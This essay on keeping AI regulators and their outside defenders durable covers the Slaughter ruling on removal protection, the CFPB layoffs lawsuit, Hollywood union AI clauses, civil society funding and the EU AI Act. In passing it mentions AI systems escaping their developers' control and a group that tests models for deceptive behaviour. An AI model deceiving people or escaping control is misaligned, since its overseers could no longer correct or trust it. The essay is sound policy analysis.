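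Suppose 25 agencies each have a 4 per cent chance of losing their protection in a given year. If those risks are independent, one agency loses its protection that year on average, and the chance that all 25 do is practically zero. Now suppose all 25 rely on one precedent, which the Court has a 4 per cent chance of overruling that year. The average is still one agency, but there is a 4 per cent chance that all 25 lose their protection on the same day and a 96 per cent chance that none do.

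Until that day, the second group looks safe. Lewis's study covers only agencies that existed while *Humphrey's Executor* was good law, so his estimates for fixed terms and party balance may not apply now that it no longer is.

Safeguards within a single agency can also fail together. A designer might give a commission fixed terms, party balance and for-cause protection, and assume that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing over a decade. If the risks were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But fixed terms and party balance both depend on for-cause protection. Without it, a president can end a commissioner's term early. The FTC's statute only limits each party to three of the five seats, so, as Michigan Public points out, a president can also dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty, which is what Trump did. The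 chance of losing all three protections is therefore much closer to 10 per cent.

In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a new law, although Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into statutes over the previous fifty years. In *Slaughter* the majority cited that case to show that a practice does not become constitutional just because Congress uses it often.

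An AI law would be safer with protections that fail for different reasons. *Slaughter* concerns federal officials, so it does not affect state regulators' protections, a union's contract or a citizen's right to sue a company. These have their own weaknesses, but a single ruling on presidential power would not remove them all.

### The tools that remain

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over commissions without restricting dismissals. Most of them can stop an agency from acting but cannot force it to act. The last column of the table gives the main way a president who wants the agency to do less could get around each one.

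| Tool | How it limits a president | How a hostile president could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum rule | The agency cannot act with too few members, so the Senate can block it by refusing nominees | Dismiss members until the agency cannot act |
| Supermajority vote | On a party-balanced board, a decision needs at least one vote from the minority party | Leave the minority's seats empty, so that no decision can pass |
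| Required procedures | The agency must follow set steps before it makes rules or decides cases | Start no new rules or cases |
| Senate consent | The Senate can reject a nominee or bargain over the choice | Use acting officials |
| Taking powers back or reorganising the agency | The president has less power to misuse | Veto the bill |

Suppose the hypothetical Model Inspection Office had five members, three from the president's party, and needed four votes to fine a developer. To use it to punish an unfriendly company, the president would need the vote of at least one member of the other party. But if he dismissed the two minority members, the remaining three could not fine anybody. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that such supermajority rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. They therefore protect an AI regulator better against abuse by a president than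 against neglect.

Senate consent still has some effect on who sits on the commissions. The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump's SEC nominees Johnson and Levine* (2026) reports that on 1 December a Senate committee voted 24 to 0 to approve a Democrat and a Republican for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another committee had just approved a nominee from each party for the commission that regulates derivatives. Lawmakers had complained for a year that neither body had its full bipartisan membership. The full Senate still has to vote, and nominations still pending when the new Congress meets in January would generally have to start again. Even if the Senate confirms the two Democrats, the president can probably dismiss them at will.

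### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) seemed to have both legal insulation and organised supporters. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police products such as mortgages and consumer loans. The Federal Reserve funds it, so it does not depend on annual funding votes in Congress. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that includes unions and consumer groups, formed before the Bureau existed and supported it from the start.

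In 2020 the Supreme Court had already struck down the rule that a president could dismiss the Bureau's single director only for cause, but it left the Bureau itself in place.

In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting director of the Bureau. Vought announced plans to cut the staff by 90 per cent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the Bureau's staff and is decades older than the Bureau, sued that month along with other plaintiffs. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction that stopped the mass layoffs. She had held hearings and found that the Bureau's leaders had tried to shut it down, as National Mortgage News' *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* reports.

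The union argued that the executive branch cannot abolish an agency that Congress created. Vought replied that there was no final decision to abolish the Bureau, so a court had nothing to review. A president who dismantles an agency by ending contracts and dismissing staff department by department, rather than by signing an order to close it, may leave his opponents without a document to challenge in court.

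The appeals court changed direction more than once. In April 2025 it allowed the Bureau to dismiss employees if it first made "a particularized assessment" that they were unnecessary for its legal duties. WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* reports that the administration then quickly moved to dismiss most of the staff, claiming that about 200 people were enough. In August a three-judge panel ruled two to one for the administration. According to JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump administration to continue layoffs*, the panel held that the union's claims failed and that Jackson had no jurisdiction over the case.

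American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case* reports that in December the full appeals court set that judgment aside and agreed to rehear the case. Dozens of lawmakers and non-profits had signed briefs supporting the union. Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB* names the Consumer Federation of America among the advocacy groups that backed it. American Banker credits the briefs with influencing the decision, but such briefs are common in important cases and their effect is hard to judge.

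In March 2026 Vought proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556. On 19 June the full court refused to let the cut go ahead immediately and sent the case back to Jackson. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026), the order did not settle how far a president may shrink an agency without Congress.

The Bureau's separate funding protected it less than its designers might have expected. In November 2025 the union asked Jackson to rule that the administration could not shut the Bureau by refusing to replenish its money from the Federal Reserve, according to Law360's *National Treasury Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*. The arrangement stops Congress from withholding the money, but the Bureau's leaders must request it. Since 2020 the president has been able to fire those leaders at will, which has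 also weakened the funding protection.

In July 2026 the Bureau's chief financial officer told the court that the Bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely, as long as its costs did not grow too fast.

### What the union's lawsuit saved

The lawsuit's clearest achievement is keeping staff at the Bureau. The Bureau's leaders said 200 people could do its legally required work, but in March 2026 it still had 1,174 employees. The courts may therefore have saved more than 900 jobs, including those of people who know how to examine banks.

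The injunction did not stop the staff from shrinking in other ways. The Bureau had 1,755 employees in 2025, according to National Mortgage News, so about a third had gone by March 2026, while the lawsuit was under way. The government also ended the lease on the Bureau's headquarters six years early. In May 2026 the Bureau said it would move all its staff to Washington. *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (Cai, 2026) notes that the move was likely to make some of them resign.

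The lawsuit has only delayed a decision on the remaining jobs. National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that in July both sides agreed to pause the case until the Senate confirmed a new director, who could keep, change or drop the plan for 556 employees. The injunction stays in force in the meantime. If nobody has been confirmed by 3 January 2027, they must tell Jackson the next day whether the pause should continue.

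A Senate committee approved Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee to lead the CFPB, by 13 votes to 11 in September. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so the next Senate may be less willing to confirm him. But rejecting him could leave the acting director in charge for longer. Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026) identifies the acting director as Mark Paoletta. He is one of the two leaders who told the court that 200 employees would be enough.

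The court orders could not make the Bureau enforce the law. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it began one public enforcement action, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). It also ended 16 orders against companies early and closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations. It still had more than a thousand employees for most or all of that year, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain why it began only one action. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) describes the Bureau as largely inoperable since Trump returned to office.

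The Bureau's leaders say they now concentrate on cases with identifiable victims and clear legal authority, and that most of the companies whose orders they ended had already paid what they owed. Some of the decline is therefore a deliberate change of policy. Courts rarely interfere with such choices, and the opinion in *Slaughter* repeats the principle that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. The Bureau still exists in law but has lost part of its working capacity.

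Private lawyers may bring some of the kinds of case that the Bureau has abandoned. *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), an article by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that the District of Columbia Bar is offering a course on how to bring them. Private suits resemble the outside enforcement that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but they work only where a statute lets private parties sue, and lawyers will prefer cases that pay. Many risky decisions by an AI developer would injure nobody at first, so there might be no client to represent.

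Ballard Spahr thinks the Bureau could regain its former standing when the next president takes office in January 2029. The surviving staff would make that easier. The Environmental Protection Agency made a similar recovery in the 1980s, with its legal powers intact. But a new director would probably have to restart the abandoned investigations with evidence several years older.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

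The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates products such as toys, was insulated differently. Its members could be removed only for cause, and its statute exempted it from White House budget review. Trump dismissed its Democratic members, and the Supreme Court allowed the dismissals in an emergency order before it ruled in *Slaughter*. The budget exemption didn't prevent them because it doesn't govern who sits on the commission.

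DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the commission among the agencies that the *Slaughter* dissenters thought would lose their independence. The commission still has its statutory powers, but the president can now in practice choose which members remain to use them. Not all organised groups had wanted to preserve its independence. Before 2025 the advocacy group Consumers' Research sued the commission, in a case that Roberts cited as an example of judges' confusion over *Humphrey's Executor*.

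The two agencies' supporters relied on different legal arguments. A dismissed commissioner's claim depends on the removal clause, and most such claims failed along with *Humphrey's Executor*. The union's claim depends on the law that created the Bureau, and *Slaughter* did not decide whether a president can ignore such a law by dismissing nearly everyone who carries it out.

The drafters of an AI law could strengthen that second kind of claim by listing specific duties, such as inspecting every frontier model before release. When the appeals court considered the Bureau's layoffs in April 2025, it asked which employees the agency needed to perform its legal duties. A regulator that must inspect 80 models a year would find it much harder to justify keeping only 20 people than one whose statute allows it to inspect but doesn't require it.

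## Watchdogs, unions and advocacy groups that predate frontier AI

The staff union that sued to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was much older than the Bureau. An AI regulator would need similar defenders, and the most likely candidates are groups that were active before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### The groups and their resources

Many groups had studied or campaigned on algorithms by 2022, but few of them worked on the most capable models.

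| Type | Examples, with founding year | Members | Main AI interests before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-rights groups | Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (1994); European Digital Rights, or EDRi (2002); Access Now (2009) | EDRi is a network of organisations; the others have no mass membership | Surveillance, personal data, facial recognition |
| Research institutes | AlgorithmWatch (2016), AI Now Institute (2017), Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) | No mass membership | Algorithms in hiring, welfare and policing |
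| AI-risk organisations | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2000), Future of Life Institute (2014) | No mass membership | Future systems that people might not be able to control |
| Union bodies | AFL-CIO (1955), UNI Global Union (2000) | Millions of workers, through member unions | Automation and monitoring at work |
| Worker groups in technology firms | Tech Workers Coalition (2014), Alphabet Workers Union (2021) | A small share of the workforce | Military contracts and working conditions |

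Unions have the strongest legal powers on this list because they can sign contracts that bind an employer. Digital-rights groups mostly use legal rights that anyone has. EPIC, for example, sues the US government for records and files complaints with regulators. In 2019 it complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a company whose software assessed job applicants partly by analysing their faces. HireVue later dropped the facial analysis. European data protection law also lets non-profit groups bring complaints on behalf of individuals. The research institutes and AI-risk organisations have no special powers, so they depend on persuading others.

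Union bodies get most of their money from dues, while most of the other groups depend on foundations and wealthy donors. The Ada Lovelace Institute is relatively secure because the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity with its own endowment, set it up and funds it.

Only the AI-risk organisations had made highly capable AI their main subject from the start, though the others had given it some attention. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors published a well-known critique of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It covered biased output, environmental costs and the difficulty of checking huge training datasets. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and founded her own research institute in December 2021.

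Several of the best-known groups in frontier AI came later. PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to developing more powerful models, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, both date from 2023. METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, became an independent organisation in December 2023, but its team began in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, as part of the Alignment Research Center.

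### Present harms and catastrophic risk

These groups have often disagreed about which dangers deserve attention. One camp focuses on harms that people already suffer, such as a family losing welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm, and the other on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their developers' control.

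The disagreement became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also argued that talk of superhuman machines helps companies sell their products by exaggerating what those products can do.

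People worried about catastrophe answer that a government cannot wait for a disaster before preparing for one. The dispute depends partly on how soon such dangers might arrive, which the two camps judge very differently, and partly on whether the same rules would address both kinds of harm.

Some oversight powers would help with both discrimination and weapons risks. An inspector with the right to see a developer's test results can look for discrimination as well as dangerous knowledge of biology, and whistleblower protection helps with either. But staff time is limited, so if the hypothetical Model Inspection Office can carry out 80 inspections a year, each inspection for weapons risks leaves one fewer for hiring software.

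The camps have cooperated on particular campaigns. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and AI-risk organisations backed California's frontier safety bill, which the governor vetoed. In 2025 charities, labour groups and AI safety campaigners pressed state attorneys general to scrutinise OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Their concerns differed, but they all wanted somebody outside OpenAI to have a say in the restructuring.

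The disagreement about priorities has continued. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) complain that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem. Of the 135 countries they assessed, 51 per cent had national frameworks on safety and security, but only 36 per cent had frameworks on AI-assisted misinformation and violence. Their index starts from human rights, so it reflects one camp's priorities more than the other's.

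Opponents of an AI regulator can exploit divisions among its supporters. A government could propose to end the Office's tests for catastrophic risks but keep its work on discrimination. Some civil rights groups might accept this, leaving defenders of the tests with few members to mobilise. *AI and Civil Society*, a report by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, recommends broader coalitions that include unions, artists and environmental movements. A regulator with duties that matter to several of these groups would be harder to dismantle piece by piece.

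### AI rules in Hollywood contracts

Hollywood's unions won binding limits on AI without a new law or regulator. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA both grew out of unions founded in 1933 and negotiate contracts with the major studios every few years. Henerson (2026) recounts in *Urges studios to "come off the sidelines"* that ChatGPT came out just as the WGA was about to begin negotiating a new contract. The WGA already had members, negotiators and a date on which the studios needed its agreement.

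In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118, and AI was one of the main issues in both strikes. The writers' contract requires studios to disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer and bars them from forcing writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

The actors' contract regulates digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines as digitally created copies of a performer's voice or likeness. The contract distinguishes replicas made as part of a job, such as by scanning an actor on set, from those made independently. Studios generally need the performer's consent to use either kind. Separate rules cover synthetic performers, which are not copies of any particular person. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes similar terms for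 cartoons, under which producers must notify the union and bargain over any synthetic voice they create.

The unions enforce these rules themselves, so a hostile U.S. president cannot stop enforcement by leaving a regulator's posts empty. A member or union official who suspects a violation can start a grievance, and an arbitrator can settle the dispute if the two sides do not. When the writers ratified their 2026 contract, Tom Fontana, president of the Guild's eastern branch, said its core work would now be enforcement while it monitored the industry's use of AI (WGA, 2026).

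Contracts have a different weakness. They expire every few years, and the union then has to get the employer to agree again, whereas opponents of a statute have to win a vote to remove it. The 2023 clauses first came up for renewal in 2026 and were renewed.

The writers' new contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the AI protections from 2023. The one addition listed in WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* is that a company must now give the Guild written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the Guild can then request a discussion. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años con los estudios* (2026) describes this as a duty to negotiate, which seems stronger than the Guild's wording. The contract does not commit companies to paying writers for such use.

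SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract adds a statement that producers do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the production, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports the union's argument that this wording, together with an arbitration provision, will restrict synthetic performers to a handful of cases. Whether it does depends on what arbitrators accept as significant. A producer could argue that saving several million dollars adds value, and the union would presumably reply that the clause is about the film, not its budget.

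Neither renewal required a strike. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) describes the actors' negotiations as free of drama. The studios may have been more willing to keep the AI clauses because they remembered the 2023 strikes, or the clauses may have cost them little so far. The evidence from one renewal fits either explanation.

The earlier strike also contributed to a $122 million loss in the writers' health plan in 2023 and 2024 by reducing the amount of work, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The new contract put $321 million into the plan, $280 million of it from the studios. The writers needed much of their limited bargaining power in 2026 for health insurance.

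Members approved both deals by large margins, but few actors voted. About 91 per cent of those who did supported the contract, on a turnout of 19 per cent. Low turnout can mean that members are content, but it is also a reason not to assume that a union's whole membership would campaign for its AI policy.

Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of the union's magazine, says the studios proposed the extra year to make the industry more stable. The extra year protects the existing clauses for longer but also delays the next chance to strengthen them, a considerable drawback when AI is changing so fast. The new four-year animation contracts, which actors ratified in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*), partly make up for this delay with regular meetings about AI between negotiations.

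These contracts regulate how studios use AI but do not let a union inspect a frontier model or delay its release. Some of the studios' parent companies, such as Amazon, also develop AI models, but the contracts cover only their film and television work. The contracts are good evidence that an established union can win and renew binding limits on AI where it already has bargaining power, but almost no union has such power inside a frontier developer.

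### Who pays for the other groups

Groups that don't collect dues need donors, and in AI many of those donors have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave the institute its largest gift in 2021, cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

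Many other AI-risk groups have relied on one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. This does not prove that the groups treat particular companies leniently. But if one donor supports ten organisations and then changes priorities, all ten can lose money in the same year, much as the loss of one precedent removed many agencies' protection.

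Testing groups also depend on developers for access to models. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but both METR and Apollo Research often need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. A developer that dislikes their findings can refuse access next time unless a law or contract guarantees it.

Unions have industry ties too. The AFL-CIO formed a partnership with Microsoft in December 2023 to discuss AI and its effects on workers. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American Federation of Teachers $23 million for a centre that trains teachers to use AI. The money is small compared with the dues of a union with more than a million members, but the centre's staff would have reason to worry if the union attacked the three companies.

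Companies also pay for research on how governments should regulate them. Google's charitable arm funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Montreal research centre that argues for more consistent AI rules across countries. Two Microsoft employees sat on the project's advisory group. The report discloses the funding and declares that its authors have no conflicts of interest. Consistent rules may well be a good idea, but they also reduce costs for companies that operate in many countries, so readers have reason to check the argument against work that such companies did not fund.

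Company-backed campaigns can be hard to recognise. Facebook helped fund the American Edge Project from the start, but the project presented itself as a coalition of organisations concerned about American technological leadership. It campaigned against tighter regulation of technology firms. A legislator who receives letters from such a coalition may not know how much of the concern would exist without the company's money.

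Foundation grants can influence what a group works on even when the donor has no commercial interest. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, admits in a foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues that funders and advocates have favoured conferences and AI literacy campaigns. He thinks they have been slower to fund independent oversight and institutions that challenge governments and companies. CIVICUS finds that many groups lack the money to hire technical experts. A group that spends its grant on teaching people about AI may have nobody to read a regulator's budget.

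### Legal pressure on critics

A company can also make criticism riskier. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's recommendations after Facebook, Instagram's owner, objected to how the group collected data from volunteers. AlgorithmWatch said it could not risk a lawsuit against such a wealthy company. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

In 2025, while OpenAI was fighting Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, its lawyers sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a group that began in 2020 as a student campaign for AI regulation.

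OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the opposition to its plans. It had some grounds for asking, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case and Musk had once funded the Future of Life Institute. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the company also demanded his private messages about California's SB 53, an AI law not at issue in the lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena, both said Musk did not fund them.

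A subpoena can hurt a small group even if a judge later narrows it, because the group needs a lawyer to respond. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his organisation after it received one. A national union with its own legal department could handle the same demand as routine work. The subpoenas also brought the groups publicity and sympathy, including some from inside OpenAI, so the overall effect on the company's critics is uncertain.

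### Employees of AI developers

Employees can see problems that outsiders cannot, and a developer would struggle to replace its best researchers. Employees have sometimes changed a company's policy. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

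Google removed that commitment in February 2025, almost seven years after making it. The company could do this on its own because nobody had a legal right to enforce the promise its employees had won. Neither of the Hollywood unions' contracts will last that long, but the studios cannot change the terms alone before the contracts expire.

Later campaigns have also relied mostly on publicity. In July 2026 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. CIVICUS credits campaigns by technology workers, including a group of Microsoft employees, with informing the public about the Israeli military's use of AI. An open letter can reveal how many insiders are worried and give legislators evidence that a concern is not confined to outside critics, but it does not oblige an employer to do anything.

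Formal union organising has made less progress. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded at Google's parent company in 2021, accepts contractors as well as employees but has no right to bargain for the whole workforce. In 2025, according to press reports, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to military uses of the company's AI.

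Even a recognised union might have little legal say over a frontier model. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but can usually refuse to bargain over what they sell. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gets the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Hollywood's unions could demand limits on AI because it threatened their members' jobs and pay, but a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has a weaker claim to bargain over its release.

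The researchers could still strike, or make safety a condition of an agreement that the company wanted for other reasons. But many hold shares that could lose value if a release is delayed, which may discourage them. Until May 2024 OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. None of the leading developers has an equivalent of the miners' safety committees, which can close part of a mine in extreme cases.

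### Measuring civil society across countries

Most of these examples come from the United States and Europe. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers much more of the world. For the period from November 2023 to September 2025, its local researchers recorded 615 initiatives led by civil society groups, an average of between four and five per country. In *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) define these groups to include unions, advocacy groups, research organisations and community groups.

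The Index scores civil society activity in four areas, such as labour and skills. Researchers can record up to six initiatives in each area and note how many of the area's topics each one addresses. The raw score for an area is the average share of topics covered, multiplied by 0.25 for one initiative, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for three and 1 for four or more.

Suppose a country has two initiatives in an area with four topics. One covers three topics and the other covers one, so the average share is 0.5, and the adjustment halves it to 0.25. The formula can also penalise extra activity. A country with four initiatives that each cover every topic scores 1. If a group starts a fifth initiative that covers only one topic, the average falls to 0.85 (4.25 ÷ 5).

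A fifth indicator records whether governments give these groups a role in AI policy. Together the five indicators account for 10 per cent of a country's total score, before a penalty is applied for harmful government uses of AI. Government policy accounts for 60 per cent, and wider conditions such as the rule of law for the remaining 30 per cent. A high overall rank is therefore weak evidence that a country's civil society is active.

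| Country | Overall rank | Civil society score (0–100) | Government AI policy score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 43 | 71 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 54 | 71 |
| Estonia | 10 | 13 | 62 |
| United States | 27 | 48 | 51 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 67 | 33 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 53 | 21 |
| South Africa | 77 | 44 | 11 |

Estonia scores well on policy but has little recorded civil society activity, while Ukraine, North Macedonia and South Africa have active groups and much weaker policies. Groups may be most active where governments have done least, or they may have campaigned without success. A single set of scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

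Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the Index measures whether activities exist, not whether they work. The Index relies on public evidence, so it may miss groups that avoid publicity because their government is hostile. It also lacks the founding dates, income and membership needed to compare pre-deployment groups with newer ones. The first edition is of little use for tracking change because it also counted universities and companies, and the two editions' overall scores are not directly comparable.

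The Index assesses the governments of Canada and the United Kingdom, which both helped pay for it through their development funding. Governments had no say in whether the Index included their country, and its data are public, so others can check the scores.

The figures on formal participation are the most relevant to durability. Of the 135 countries, 73 have a national AI policy or equivalent. Adams and colleagues found that governments consulted civil society groups while drafting 37 policies, but only 25 policies provide for continuing participation or oversight. In one part of their report they count 40 countries with a working mechanism for participation, and in another they count 36, so the exact number is uncertain.

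A group that a government consulted only during drafting has no formal role when a later government cuts the regulator's staff. A permanent seat on an advisory body would give the group a better chance of noticing the cuts, though a hostile government may stop convening the body. The group would at least see that meetings had stopped, and could publicise this or, if the law requires meetings, challenge it in court.

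## Europe and the United Kingdom: what organised groups won and what was later revised

European data protection law is the nearest precedent for an AI regulator that combines strong legal insulation with a right for outside groups to bring complaints. The EU treaties require independent authorities to supervise how companies and governments use personal data. Removing that requirement would take the agreement of every member state, which is much harder to get than a vote to repeal a statute. The EU's AI Act borrowed parts of this design, while Britain's AI Security Institute has none of it.

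### Data protection authorities and their complainants

The Court of Justice of the European Union has upheld the independence of data protection authorities against several governments. In 2010 it ruled against Germany, whose state governments supervised the authorities responsible for private companies. Germany argued that in a democracy elected governments must answer for what such authorities do, much as the US Supreme Court argued in *Slaughter* sixteen years later. The European court replied that parliaments could still appoint the authorities' leaders and define their powers by law. It held that even the risk of political influence over the authorities' decisions violated the requirement of independence.

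At the start of 2012, Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, with a new authority, almost three years before his six-year term ended. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that cutting his term short was unlawful, because officials who can lose their posts early may obey the government to keep them. Jóri had about five months of his term left by then, and he did not get his job back.

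An authority that is free to act against a government's wishes may still choose not to act. Ireland's data protection authority supervises Meta, Google and Apple because their European headquarters are there. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked it to stop Facebook sending his data to the United States. It declined to investigate, so he went to court. His litigation led the Court of Justice to strike down two successive transatlantic data agreements, in 2015 and 2020. The Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, ten years after his complaint, and only because a board of European authorities overruled its plan not to impose a fine.

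By then Schrems had founded noyb, a group that brings privacy complaints across Europe. When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, noyb complained on the first day about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The French authority, which had also received a similar complaint from a French group, fined Google €50 million within eight months. The Irish authority took until January 2023 to fine Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. Both authorities had the same guarantee of independence and the same persistent complainant, so neither factor explains the difference in speed. The difference was partly procedural, because the Irish cases required consultation with other countries' authorities and the French case did not.

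Most complaints produce much less. Using the authorities' own figures, noyb calculated that about 1.3 per cent of the authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In 2023 it said that more than 85 per cent of its own 800 or so complaints were still undecided. The fine rate understates enforcement, because many complaints are minor and a company may fix a problem without being fined. In 2021, for example, noyb sent draft complaints about misleading cookie banners to more than 500 companies, which by noyb's count corrected 42 per cent of the violations within a month. It then filed 422 formal complaints about the rest.

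The GDPR also lets complainants sue an authority that does nothing. After waiting more than three years for a decision on its complaint about Spotify, noyb sued the Swedish authority and won in November 2022. The authority fined Spotify about €5 million in June 2023. Fire-alarm oversight usually depends on a legislator choosing to respond, but here a court could order the authority to decide.

These authorities have already dealt with frontier AI. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month. A year later, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave false information about people. The staff, powers and complainants were in place before the technology arrived, but a law about personal data does not cover a model that helps someone attack a power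 grid.

### What the AI Act coalition won

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By that November, a year before ChatGPT came out, more than 100 groups coordinated by European Digital Rights had published joint demands for changes. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* puts the coalition at 150 groups. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023), the coalition's main aims included bans on the most intrusive systems, human rights impact assessments, a way for people to seek redress, and safeguards for asylum seekers.

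The groups had much less money than their opponents. Technology companies spent €113 million a year on lobbying in the EU. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wrote the report for the Fund, surveyed nine organisations involved in the negotiations. Only one thought it had the skills for the next stage, and none felt fully prepared financially. The sample is small, and organisations have a reason to tell a funder that they need money, but these groups were close to the negotiations.

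The European Parliament adopted many of the coalition's proposals in June 2023, but it then had to agree a final text with the national governments, which wanted more freedom for their police and border agencies. The table compares the coalition's aims with the result, as described in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024).

| What the coalition sought | What the 2024 Act contains |
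|---|---|
| A ban on live facial recognition in public places | A ban for police, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
| A ban on emotion recognition | A ban only in workplaces and education |
| A ban on predictive policing | A ban only on systems that profile individuals; forecasts about areas remain legal |
| Human rights impact assessments | Assessments by public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems, with no binding duty to consult the people affected |
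| A means of redress | Anyone can complain to a national authority, which need not issue a decision |
| Safeguards for migrants | Several exemptions for migration authorities |

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. A company can exempt its own product by judging that it poses no significant risk. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Iwańska and colleagues call the bans a major win for civil society but report that many groups were disappointed with the final text.

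The Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. The Future of Life Institute had pressed for such rules since 2021. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and a group of academics more concerned about present harms also called for the Act to cover these models. France, Germany and Italy suggested in November 2023 that developers should follow codes of conduct instead. The final Act requires all developers of these models to keep technical documentation and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risks" are also legally bound to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

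Organised groups won these rules partly because ChatGPT's success made it hard for legislators to defend an AI law that left out the best-known AI product. The Institute's early work may still have mattered, because it had proposals ready when politicians started looking for them.

### An AI Office inside the Commission

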